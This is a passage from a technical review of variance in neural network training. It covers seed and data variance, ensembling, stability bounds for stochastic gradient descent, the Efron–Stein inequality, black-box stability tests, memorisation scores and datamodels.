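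With the best penalty, these two terms almost disappear. The bias rises, but the sum of squared bias and variance falls from 1.55 to 0.56. Lin and Dobriban write that they do not fully understand why the interaction is so large. Part of the reason may be that the matrix $Z$ depends on both the inputs and the first-layer weights, so a dataset that makes $Z$ nearly singular with one seed may not do so with another.

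Choosing the best penalty at every width removes the peak in test error, but the variance can still peak. With the same signal and noise, and as many examples as input dimensions, the variance is highest when the number of features is about 80% of the number of input dimensions, before the threshold, while the test error keeps falling as the width grows. Yang and colleagues also found a peak in variance alongside falling test error in ResNets trained on clean labels.

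These calculations assume the exact ridge regression solution. Liu, Suykens and Cevher (2021), in *On the Double Descent of Random Features Models Trained with SGD*, instead analysed stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. As width grows, their bounds on the bias fall, while their bounds on the variance rise and then fall.

### Averaging over seeds and over datasets

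The interaction can be removed by averaging over either source. Suppose an experimenter trains a network for every combination of $k_S$ independent datasets and $k_R$ seeds, and averages all the outputs. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{V_S}{k_S} + \frac{V_R}{k_R} + \frac{V_{SR}}{k_S k_R} .$$

In the small-penalty column of the table, $V_S$ is 0.32, $V_R$ is 0.13 and $V_{SR}$ is 1.03. The variance of one network is 1.47. Averaging 16 networks reduces it to 0.39 with 16 seeds on one dataset, 0.21 with one seed on 16 datasets, and 0.18 with four seeds on each of four datasets. All three designs divide $V_{SR}$ by 16, so the best design depends only on $V_S$ and $V_R$. Adlam and Pennington show that the best ratio $k_S/k_R$ is $V_S/V_R$, here about 2.4 datasets per seed. In their model, extra seeds usually reduce the variance more than extra datasets do when networks are narrow, and less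 when they are wide.

The formula requires fresh datasets. Bagging draws its samples from a single dataset, so the samples are not independent and the reduction is generally smaller. Someone with 16 fresh datasets could also pool them to train one network on 16 times as much data.

Averaging over seeds needs no new data. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that with a very small penalty, averaging over infinitely many seeds removes the peak and gives the same result as making a single model infinitely wide, provided that $w > m$. In the cases they tested, the infinite average also did better than a single model with the best penalty. But an ensemble of $K$ models has $K$ times as many features as one of its members. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that if the total number of features is fixed and the penalty is tuned, one large model has a risk at least as low as that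 of an ensemble of smaller ones.

### Networks that learn their features

A real network changes its hidden layers during training, so the random-feature results apply most directly to lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the network's output is almost linear in their change. The gradients at the start of training then act as fixed random features.

d'Ascoli and colleagues tested this with a five-layer network on a simplified version of CIFAR-10, which reduced each image to ten numbers and the labels to two classes. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes training lazier, because small weight changes are then enough to fit the labels. With a constant of 100, the test error of an average over 20 seeds was roughly flat beyond the threshold, as in the random-feature model. With a constant of 10, the error dipped near the threshold and then rose with width,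 so the theory no longer described the curve.

Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, measured how variance depends on both width $w$ and dataset size $m$. They trained three-layer networks to reproduce polynomials, using 20 datasets and 20 seeds for each setting, or 400 networks. Most of the variance came from the seed. For lazy networks, the error exceeds that of an infinitely wide network by an amount proportional to $1/w$, while the infinitely wide network's error falls as $1/m^2$. The two are comparable at about $\sqrt w$ examples, and beyond that seed variance makes up most of the error. Making the network 100 times wider raises this threshold only 10-fold. The experiments confirmed the square-root rule for this task.

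Neal and colleagues, by contrast, found that the data caused most of the variance in very wide networks. The difference may come from the task, because the polynomial labels contain no noise and the infinite-width error falls quickly as the dataset grows, which leaves the seed as the main source of error.

Networks that learned their features reached the variance-limited stage later than lazy ones and had lower seed variance at every dataset size. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) gives $1/w$ as the asymptotic rate for their variance between initialisations too, but notes that further corrections can build up late in training. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) confirms that feature learning can reduce this variance in two-layer networks. In deeper networks, the random variation in the features can accumulate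 from layer to layer.

Feature learning can also raise the data variance. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, analysed ridge regression on the features of an infinitely wide linear network after one step of gradient descent. Infinite width removes the effect of the seed, so all the variance comes from the data. The step multiplies every ridge prediction by the same factor $c \ge 1$, which approaches a constant for large datasets. A factor of 1.1 raises the variance by 21%. With a small penalty, the step also lowers the bias. Exchanging higher variance for lower bias reduces the test error only if the inputs vary strongly in a direction that matters for the target. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the step never beats ordinary ridge regression with the best penalty.

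The interpolation peak can also occur in models that learn features. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), a second stage of training greatly reduced the peak in a feature-learning model's error but did not eliminate it.

*Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports how the test loss of small fully connected networks changed with training set size on three regression tasks. As the training set grew, the mean and standard deviation of the loss fell at about the same rate, so the relative spread between runs stayed roughly constant. This spread is in the test loss rather than in the networks' predictions.

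No exact formula yet gives the data, seed and interaction variance of a deep nonlinear network that learns its features. According to *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025), existing theories of such networks describe their typical behaviour over random initial weights, and the calculations become intractable as the training set and the number of steps grow. Infinite-width theories are easier to use, but according to *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026), they overestimate performance when the dataset is large relative to the model.

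*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) avoids the infinite-width limit by following a network's path during training. It divides the training outputs into directions in which training reduces the loss, called the "signal channel", and directions in which it does not. Label noise outside the signal channel does not affect any test prediction, so only noise within it adds variance. The division explains the noise in a particular run, but because it depends on the path, it does not give the variance in advance from the width and the dataset size. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), a review of the field, describes the interpolation threshold as a critical point at which the variance diverges. It also describes the theory of how large networks learn and generalise as still incomplete.

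## Gradient descent with one training example replaced

Theorists can bound a deep network's variance without an exact formula by studying what happens when they replace one training example, rather than the whole dataset, and train again. If the result can change only slightly, the training procedure is stable. Stability limits both the prediction variance and the generalisation gap, which is the risk minus the average loss on the training set.

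### Uniform and average stability

Let $S$ be a training set of $m$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the same set with a fresh example $z_i'$ in place of $z_i$. Write $\ell(S,R;z)$ for the loss on an example $z$ of the network that the procedure produces from $S$ and the seed $R$. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, call a procedure $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if

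$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[\ell(S,R;z) - \ell(S',R;z)\big] \le \epsilon$$

for every example $z$ and every two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. The expectation averages over the seed only. The inequality must hold for the worst training set, the worst replacement and the worst test example, even if the data distribution would never produce them.

The idea comes from *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002), which studies procedures without a seed and removes an example instead of replacing it. Replacing an example means removing the old one and adding a new one, so a limit of $\epsilon$ for removal implies a limit of $2\epsilon$ for replacement. The paper calls a procedure stable only if its limit falls in proportion to $1/m$, and shows that ridge regression and support vector machines, a family of classifiers with a penalty on large weights, meet this condition.

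Weaker definitions of stability replace some of the worst cases with averages over the data distribution. Bousquet and Elisseeff define hypothesis stability and pointwise hypothesis stability, both for removing one training example. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) credit data-dependent stability to Kuzborskij and Lampert and on-average stability to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

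| Definition | Training set | Example removed or replaced | Loss measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Worst case | Worst case | Worst-case example |
| Data-dependent | Average | Worst case | Worst-case example |
| Hypothesis | Average | Average | An average new example |
| Pointwise hypothesis | Average | Average | The removed example |
| On-average | Average | Average | The replacement $z_i'$ |

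### The generalisation gap equals an average stability

The expected generalisation gap equals the procedure's on-average stability. The proof assumes only that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

The replacement $z_i'$ is not in $S$, so the expected loss on it, $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(S,R;z_i')$, is the risk. The expected training loss is the average over $i$ of $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(S,R;z_i)$. Now swap the names of $z_i$ and $z_i'$. They have the same distribution and are independent of everything else, so the swap leaves every expectation unchanged. But it turns $S$ into $S^{(i)}$, so $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(S,R;z_i) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(S^{(i)},R;z_i')$. Subtracting the training loss from the risk gives

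$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(S,R;z_i') - \ell(S^{(i)},R;z_i')\big].$$

Both losses on the right are for the same example, which is in $S^{(i)}$ but not in $S$. The expected gap is therefore the average amount by which the loss on an example falls when that example is put into the training set. If the procedure is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable, no term can exceed $\epsilon$ in size, so neither can the expected gap.

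A learner that outputs the average of its training examples illustrates the identity. If it averages 100 examples from a distribution with variance 1, its expected squared error is 1.01 on a new example and 0.99 on a training example, a gap of 0.02.

### Two runs on nearly the same data

Hardt and colleagues derived stability bounds for stochastic gradient descent, which at step $t$ picks one training example and moves the weights $w$ a distance $\alpha_t$ times the gradient of the loss on that example, in the direction that lowers the loss. Their simplest bound makes three assumptions about the loss as a function of the weights:

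- It is $L$-Lipschitz: moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes the loss by at most $Ld$. The gradient is then never longer than $L$.
- It is $\beta$-smooth: moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes the gradient by at most $\beta d$.
- It is convex: it curves upwards or is flat along every line, like a bowl.

Two runs start from the same weights, train on sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one position, and visit the positions in the same order. The proof can pair the runs this way because the definition of stability averages over seeds. Let $d_t$ be the distance between their weights before step $t$. It starts at zero, and each step falls into one of two cases.

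With probability $1 - 1/m$, both runs pick the same example. Their gradients may still differ because their weights do, but if the loss is convex and $\alpha_t \le 2/\beta$, the step cannot increase the distance between their weights. For the one-dimensional loss $\beta w^2/2$, a step multiplies each run's weight by $1-\alpha_t\beta$, so it multiplies the distance between the runs by $|1-\alpha_t\beta|$, which is at most 1.

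With probability $1/m$, the two runs pick the position where their datasets differ. Each run then moves by at most $\alpha_t L$, so the distance between their weights grows by at most $2\alpha_t L$.

The expected growth per step is therefore at most $2\alpha_t L/m$. Summing over $T$ steps bounds the expected distance, and multiplying by $L$ converts distance into loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[d_{T+1}] \le \frac{2L}{m}\sum_{t=1}^T \alpha_t, \qquad \epsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{m}\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t .$$

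With $L = 1$, 50,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, ten epochs (passes over the data) take 500,000 steps. The step sizes add up to 5,000, and the bound is 0.2. If every example comes up once per epoch, the replaced example comes up exactly ten times and adds at most 0.02 to the distance each time.

The bound no longer grows with training time if the loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as $\gamma w^2/2$ in every direction. Adding weight decay to a convex loss has this effect. Hardt and colleagues assume a constant step size $\alpha \le 1/\beta$ and keep the weights within a bounded region, because the gradients of such a loss grow without limit elsewhere. A step on a shared example now multiplies the distance by at most $1-\alpha\gamma$. The distance stops growing when this shrinkage balances the expected growth of $2\alpha L/m$, which gives

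$$\epsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{\gamma m}$$

for any number of steps. With $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.004.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, and a step on a shared example can then multiply the distance by up to $1+\alpha_t\beta$. Over many steps this compounds. Hardt and colleagues limit the growth by requiring step sizes that shrink at least as fast as $c/t$, for some constant $c$, and a loss between 0 and 1. They also use the fact that the two runs are identical until the replaced example first comes up. The probability that it has come up by step $t_0$ is at most $t_0/m$, and such cases add at most $t_0/m$ to the expected difference in loss. In all other cases the runs separate only after $t_0$, when the steps are already small. Choosing the $t_0$ that approximately minimises the total gives, with $q = \beta c$,

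$$\epsilon \le \frac{1+1/q}{m-1}\,(2cL^2)^{\frac{1}{q+1}}\,T^{\frac{q}{q+1}} .$$

With $L = \beta = c = 1$ and the same 500,000 steps, this bound is 0.04. The convex bound for the same shrinking step sizes is about 0.0005. A constant step size of 0.01 would require $c$ to be 5,000, which raises the non-convex bound to about 10. That bound is useless because the loss never exceeds 1.

Clipping the gradients tightens the bounds by lowering $L$, and dropout in effect does the same. Weight decay tightens them in the non-convex case by lowering the expansion factor. Ordinary gradient descent uses every example at every step, so the two runs differ from the first step. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for it on non-convex losses.

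*Train faster, generalize better* also reports the paired experiment on real networks: convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large photograph collection), and a recurrent network on a language-modelling dataset. Two copies of each network were trained with the same seed on datasets that differed in one random example, and the distance between their weights was recorded every 100 updates. The distance grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. It tended to rise and fall with the generalisation gap, and halving the step size roughly halved the gap. On ImageNet, the copies drifted apart faster when the differing example appeared at the start of each epoch than at the end. The mechanism in the proof therefore appears in practice, but the non-convex bound greatly overstates its effect.

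### From one example to a whole new dataset

The Efron–Stein inequality turns a limit on the effect of one example into a limit on variance. For any function $f$ of $m$ independent examples,

$$\mathrm{Var}_S\,f(S) \le \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\big(f(S)-f(S^{(i)})\big)^2 .$$

Here $f(S)$ is the network's output on one fixed input, with the seed held fixed. The inequality follows from revealing the examples one at a time, where $D_i$ is the change in the expected output when $z_i$ is revealed. Each $D_i$ averages to zero given the examples before it, so the changes are uncorrelated and the variance of $f$ is the sum of the $\mathbb{E}D_i^2$. Each $D_i$ is also the average, over the examples not yet revealed, of the difference between $f(S)$ and its mean over redraws of $z_i$. Averaging cannot increase a mean square, so $\mathbb{E}D_i^2$ is at most the variance from redrawing $z_i$ alone.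 That variance is half the mean squared difference between two draws, which is also why two training runs are enough for an estimate.

If replacing an example changes the output by $b$ in root mean square, averaged over the $m$ positions, the inequality becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}_S\,f(S) \le \frac{m b^2}{2}.$$

For the averaging learner, one replacement changes the output by $(z_i'-z_i)/m$, so $b^2 = 2/m^2$ and the bound is $1/m$, exactly the true variance.

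Two independent datasets differ in all $m$ examples, and if all $m$ changes had effects in the same direction, adding them up would give a bound $m$ times larger. The inequality avoids this factor because the effects of independent examples partly cancel. Baslingker and Virág (2026), in *The Efron-Stein inequality for identically distributed pairs*, prove that the inequality still holds if each example and its replacement are dependent but interchangeable. They also give a counterexample in which the two merely have the same distribution and the extra factor of $m$ appears in full.

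How fast $b$ falls as the dataset grows decides whether the variance bound is useful:

| Change from one replacement, $b$ | Variance bound, $m$ = 50,000 | Variance bound, $m$ = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $20/m$ (0.0004 at 50,000) | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| $1/\sqrt m$ (0.0045 at 50,000) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 at every size | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The last row is the convex example above, assuming the output, like the loss, changes by at most 1 per unit of weight distance. An output between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so a bound of 1,000 is useless. Training for ten epochs on more data makes the bound even larger, because the step sizes add up to more. The step sizes would have to add up to about 79 instead of 5,000 for the bound to fall to 0.25.

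The middle row reflects a real limit rather than a weak proof. A learner that adds up $m$ random values of $+1$ or $-1$ and divides by $\sqrt m$ has $b = \sqrt{2/m}$, yet its variance is 1 at every dataset size. A uniform stability of $1/\sqrt m$ therefore guarantees a small expected generalisation gap, at most 0.0045 for 50,000 examples, but does not guarantee that the variance of predictions shrinks as the dataset grows.

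The two runs share a seed, so the inequality bounds $V_S + V_{SR}$, the data variance plus the interaction of data and seed. It does not bound $V_R$, the variance from the seed alone. For example, a procedure that ignores its data and returns a different random function for each seed is perfectly stable.

The Efron–Stein inequality bounds only the variance. The 2019 paper *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules* applies a stronger version to stable learning procedures to bound the probability of large deviations.

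### True labels and random labels

Uniform stability is defined over every possible training set, so it cannot depend on how the examples are labelled. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) raises this as an objection to the analysis by Hardt and colleagues. Suppose a network trains until it has memorised 50,000 photographs with labels drawn at random from ten classes. It misclassifies none of the training photographs and 90% of new ones, a gap of 0.9. The expected gap cannot exceed the uniform stability, so the uniform stability for the error rate must be at least 0.9. The same training procedure has the same uniform stability on correctly labelled photographs. If the gap there is only 0.1, uniform stability cannot explain the smaller gap.

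Hardt and Recht accept the objection in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), writing that uniform stability "ultimately cannot explain" how large networks generalise. They leave open whether a weaker, data-dependent kind of stability could. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that the worst-case definition makes guarantees easy to derive but can be too strict for large non-convex models.

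The objection does not apply to the Efron–Stein bound, because $b$ is an average over datasets from the actual distribution. Random labels can make $b$ larger, since a network that memorises a photograph's label will change its output on that photograph when the label changes. But $b$ depends on the data as well as the training procedure, and somebody has to derive or measure it, for example by retraining many times on different subsets.

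Data-dependent stability averages over training sets but uses the worst-case test example. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker show why this is still pessimistic with a two-dimensional classification task, where the point at which replacing one training example can change the loss most usually lies far from any data. On-average stability avoids the problem by measuring the loss only on examples drawn from the data distribution.

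Another approach measures the weights instead of the loss. A procedure has on-average model stability $\epsilon$, a definition by Lei and Ying, if

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb{E}\,\|w(S,R)-w(S^{(i)},R)\|^2 \le \epsilon^2,$$

where $w(S,R)$ are the trained weights. This is the same sum that appears in the Efron–Stein inequality. Applied to each weight in turn, the inequality limits the total variance of the weights across datasets to $m\epsilon^2/2$ for a shared seed. If the output changes by at most $G$ per unit of weight distance, then $b \le G\epsilon$.

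### Tighter bounds

On-average model stability also removes the need for the Lipschitz assumption. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) uses the fact that a non-negative $\beta$-smooth loss satisfies $\|\nabla\ell\|^2 \le 2\beta\ell$. An example with a loss near zero therefore has a small gradient and hardly moves the weights, so replacing it has little effect. Unlike uniform stability, the resulting bound depends on the labels, through the training loss during optimization.

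Lei and colleagues used this method to study momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each update. Hardt and colleagues had suggested that momentum might speed up training but worsen generalisation. For smooth convex losses, Lei and colleagues show that momentum worsens the stability bound by at most a factor of order $1/(1-\rho)^{3/2}$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of the sum carried over to the next step. This expression is about 32 for the common choice $\rho = 0.9$, and it does not grow with the number of steps. The result does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

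A separate line of work concerns the gap of a single training run. The swapping argument limits only the average gap over datasets, and a particular dataset can have a much larger one. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $M$ and a procedure without a seed is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable. Each known bound on the gap that holds with probability at least $1-p$ has a sampling term of order $M\sqrt{\log(1/p)/m}$, which would be there even for a fixed network, plus a term for stability. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, trace how the stability term has shrunk:

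| Result | Order of the stability term | Factor at $m$ = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | $\epsilon\sqrt{m\log(1/p)}$ | $\sqrt m \approx 224$ |
| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2020) | $\epsilon\log m\,\log(1/p)$ | $\log m \approx 11$ |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | $\epsilon\log(1/p)$ | 1 |

The factors leave out constants and the dependence on $p$. With $\epsilon = 1/\sqrt m$, the newest bound shrinks as the dataset grows, but the oldest does not. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also prove that no better bound is possible in the worst case under uniform stability alone. For procedures with a seed, they prove a corresponding bound on the root-mean-square gap over seeds, which holds for most training sets.

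*Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) proves uniform-stability bounds for deep networks of finite width trained with an optimiser that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) defines stability for a random set of weight vectors instead of one trained network, and uses this definition to improve several data-dependent bounds.

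### Why retraining cannot certify stability

Where theory gives no useful bound, one can remove an example, retrain, and measure how much the predictions change. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2022) proves that such experiments can establish very little unless the experimenter has far more data than one training set.

They call a procedure stable at size $m$ if the probability is at most $\delta$ that removing one example, with the seed unchanged, changes the prediction on a new input by more than a tolerance $\tau$. A black-box test may run the procedure on any datasets, real or simulated, but cannot examine how it works. For every unstable procedure and every data distribution, the test must have probability at most $a$ of wrongly certifying the procedure as stable.

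A simple test splits the available data into $\kappa$ separate training sets of size $m$, trains with and without one example on each, and counts the large changes. If the true probability of a large change is $\delta^*$, Kim and Barber prove that no valid test can certify a stable procedure with a probability above

$$a\left(\frac{1-\delta^*}{1-\delta}\right)^{\kappa}.$$

Under mild conditions the simple test reaches this limit, so more elaborate resampling would not help. The following values are for a perfectly stable procedure ($\delta^* = 0$), with $a$ and $\delta$ both 10%:

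| Separate training sets, $\kappa$ | Highest possible chance of a certificate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 6 | 19% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 22 | 100% |

With only one training set's worth of data, a test certifies a perfectly stable procedure as stable 11% of the time, barely more often than it is allowed to certify an unstable one. Certifying a procedure with near certainty for training sets of 50,000 examples would take about 1.1 million examples. An experimenter with 50,000 examples in total could do so only for training sets of about 2,300.

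The proof modifies a training procedure to make it unstable in a way that a test will probably miss. It picks an input $x^*$ that the test will never try by chance, and changes the data distribution slightly so that a training set of $m$ examples contains $x^*$ with probability just over 10%. The modified procedure produces a ruined network whenever it trains on $m$ examples that include $x^*$, and otherwise behaves like the original. This makes it unstable, but an experimenter with $m$ examples has an almost 90% chance of not having $x^*$ among them, and will then see exactly what the original procedure would have produced. A valid test can certify the modified procedure at most 10% of the time, so it can certify the original at most $0.10/0.90$, or about 11%, of the time. Knowing that the trained models are simple, for example linear, hardly helps, because the instability is hidden in the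 training procedure.

This argument needs infinitely many possible inputs or labels. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends it to finite sets and adds a limit on computation, the total number of training examples that the test may feed to the procedure over all its runs. If this limit allows $k$ full training runs, replacing $\kappa$ with $k$ in the formula gives a second upper limit, because a procedure might fail only for a rare group of seeds, which a few runs would miss. Lack of data stops being an obstacle only if the test can try essentially every possible value, which is feasible for the ten labels of CIFAR-10 but not for its photographs, each made of 3,072 numbers.

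Variance estimates from repeated training remain unbiased despite these limits, but a few runs cannot rule out that one dataset in ten gives a very different network. Assumption-free validity is also a strict requirement, because it must hold even for training procedures designed to fail on a single rare input, which nobody would deliberately use.

One way around the limits is to change the procedure, for example by averaging models trained on random samples, which guarantees stability by construction. Another is to analyze the training computation on a particular dataset. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker run this computation with ranges instead of single numbers, and obtain a region that contains every set of weights the procedure could reach if up to $k$ examples changed, for a fixed seed. The range of losses over that region gives a proven bound on the effect of the changes for that dataset.

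To extend the result from one dataset to the whole distribution, they compute limits for several values of $k$, discount those for more distant datasets, and take the largest. They prove that, with high probability over the observed dataset, the largest discounted limit times a correction factor bounds the expected generalisation gap. At 95% confidence and with their default discount, the factor is about 3.9. The computation takes a constant multiple of the normal training time.

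Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on a two-dimensional toy problem, on small networks for MNIST, and on classifiers trained on top of existing image and language models. Their bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier bounds that were also proven. Numerical estimates of Kuzborskij and Lampert's data-dependent bound repeatedly fell below the true gap on the toy problem. But the ranges in the new method widen with every layer and training step, so its bounds loosen and can become too large to be useful for deeper networks and longer training.

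## Thousands of networks trained on random subsets to find which examples matter

Retraining can estimate how much each example in a particular dataset matters, though it cannot certify that a training procedure is stable. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, made such estimates for MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by training thousands of networks on random subsets of each.

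They wanted to test Feldman's theory of why networks fit labels that the rest of the data does not support, such as those of very unusual photographs. According to the theory, natural data contains many rare subtypes. A network that sees only one example of a subtype has to memorise that example's label to classify other members of the subtype correctly. It cannot distinguish such an example from a mislabelled one, so it memorises both.

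### Memorisation and influence scores

Let $S$ be a dataset of $n$ examples and $S^{\setminus i}$ the same dataset without example $i$, whose input is $x_i$ and label $y_i$. If $\hat y(x; S, R)$ is the label that a network trained on $S$ with seed $R$ predicts for $x$, the memorisation score of example $i$ is

$$\mathrm{mem}_i = \Pr_R\big[\hat y(x_i; S, R) = y_i\big] - \Pr_R\big[\hat y(x_i; S^{\setminus i}, R) = y_i\big].$$

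A score near 0 means training on the example makes no difference to whether networks classify it correctly. A score near 1 means they classify it correctly only if they trained on it. The influence score of example $i$ on a test example is the same difference in accuracy, measured on the test example. These scores describe individual examples in a real dataset, and uniform stability is their worst-case counterpart.

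Because the generalisation gap equals the training procedure's on-average stability, the average memorisation score over a dataset is approximately the gap between training and test accuracy. Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 networks, trained on 70% of the data, classified 72.3% of test images correctly, so their average score should be at most about 0.28.

### One pool of networks for every example

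Estimating the score of example $i$ directly takes many training runs without it, repeated for every example. Feldman and Zhang estimated that getting the standard deviation below 0.1 for 50,000 examples would take millions of runs. They instead trained each network on a random subset of the data and used every network to score every example.

The table illustrates the method with an invented pool of four photographs, A to D, and six networks that each train on two of them. A 1 means the network classifies the photograph correctly. T is a test photograph.

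| Network | Trained on | A | B | C | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A, C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | A, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | B, D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | C, D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Memorisation score | | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | |

All three networks that trained on C classify it correctly, as does one of the three that did not, so C's score is $1 - 1/3 = 0.67$. All three networks that trained on B classify T correctly, as does one of the other three, so B's influence on T is also 0.67. C's influence on T is −0.67, mostly because C takes one of only two places in a subset, so subsets with C are less likely to include B. This effect is negligible in a pool of 50,000.

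Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training data. About 2,800 of the CIFAR-100 networks were trained on any given image and 1,200 were not. Leaving out one image at a time and training 1,200 networks for each of the 50,000 images would take 60 million runs, 15,000 times as many.

The method takes less computation because it estimates a slightly different quantity, the average effect of adding an example to a random training set of $0.7n$ examples. Larger subsets would bring this quantity closer to the original definition, but fewer networks would then exclude each example.

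### How the error shrinks with the number of runs

Suppose there are $N$ networks and each trains on a fraction $q$ of the data. About $qN$ networks include example $i$, and each classifies the photograph of interest correctly with probability $p_1$. The other $(1-q)N$ do so with probability $p_0$. A single outcome is 0 or 1, with variance $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. The runs are independent, so the variance of the estimated score is

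$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{qN} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{(1-q)N} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4q(1-q)N}.$$

The standard deviation therefore falls as $1/\sqrt N$, so halving it takes four times as many networks. The number of examples does not appear in the formula. With $q = 0.7$, the standard deviation is at most 0.017 for 4,000 networks and 0.024 for 2,000.

Feldman and Zhang's formal bound on the mean squared error is about four times larger, because their proof assumes separate networks for the two probabilities and allows for unlucky draws of the subsets. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) relies on this bound with only 250 networks trained on half-size subsets. The bound is then 0.016, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.13, so it cannot guarantee that a single score of 0.2 differs from zero.

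A search for the largest scores favors pairs whose estimates are too high by chance, because they are more likely to pass a threshold. To measure this selection effect, Feldman and Zhang ran their search for high-influence pairs on CIFAR-100 twice, with 2,000 networks each time. The searches found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list also appeared in the other.

### What the networks memorised

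About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6 points. The memorised examples were unusual photographs, outliers or mislabelled images. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 examples scored above 0.25. Memorisation played a much smaller role on MNIST, where the digits vary little.

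Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of training and test examples from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test example.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test examples affected | Affected by only one training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 1,298 |

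Removing the training examples in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of the drop was on the 888 affected test images, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. The drop would probably be smaller on a new test set, since these training images were chosen for their effect on this test set.

Training only the last layer on each subset was 720 times faster, but it found just 38 CIFAR-100 examples with scores above 0.25. The earlier layers came from a network trained on the full dataset, so they had already learned from the examples that each subset left out.

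*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) disputes the name of the score. If networks fit every example they train on, the first probability is 1, and the score is the error rate on that example among networks that did not see it. On this view, the score measures how well the rest of the data generalises to the example. The recomputed CIFAR-100 scores had two separate peaks. If networks always fit an example with score $s$ when they train on it, then whether a network that did not see the example classifies it correctly has variance $s(1-s)$. This variance is highest at $s = 0.5$, so runs disagree most about examples with intermediate scores.

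### Datamodels

A datamodel predicts a network's output on one chosen input from the list of examples in its training set. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used a linear one:

$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i ,$$

where $S'$ is the training subset and $\theta_i$ is the fixed amount that example $i$ adds when it is present. The output is the margin, the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Each CIFAR-10 test image has its own 50,000 weights, fitted by linear regression with a penalty that sets many of them to zero.

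Ilyas and colleagues fitted the weights using 300,000 small ResNets, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. Each network took 17 seconds to train on a single processor, so a machine with eight could train 40,000 a day. They also trained 2.85 million networks on subsets containing 10%, 20% or 75% of the data. Without a penalty, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 networks predicted worse than one fitted to 10,000 with the best penalty.

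To test the predictions, they drew new subsets, trained 100 networks on each and averaged the margins. The correlation between predicted and average margins was above 0.99. This correlation pools all the test images, so it partly reflects which images are easy, but the relation was also visible for individual images. Averaging 100 networks removes most of the variance from the random seed, which can't be predicted from the training subset.

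The weights also predicted the effect of removing chosen training images. For about half of 300 test images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to make networks misclassify that test image on average. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough.

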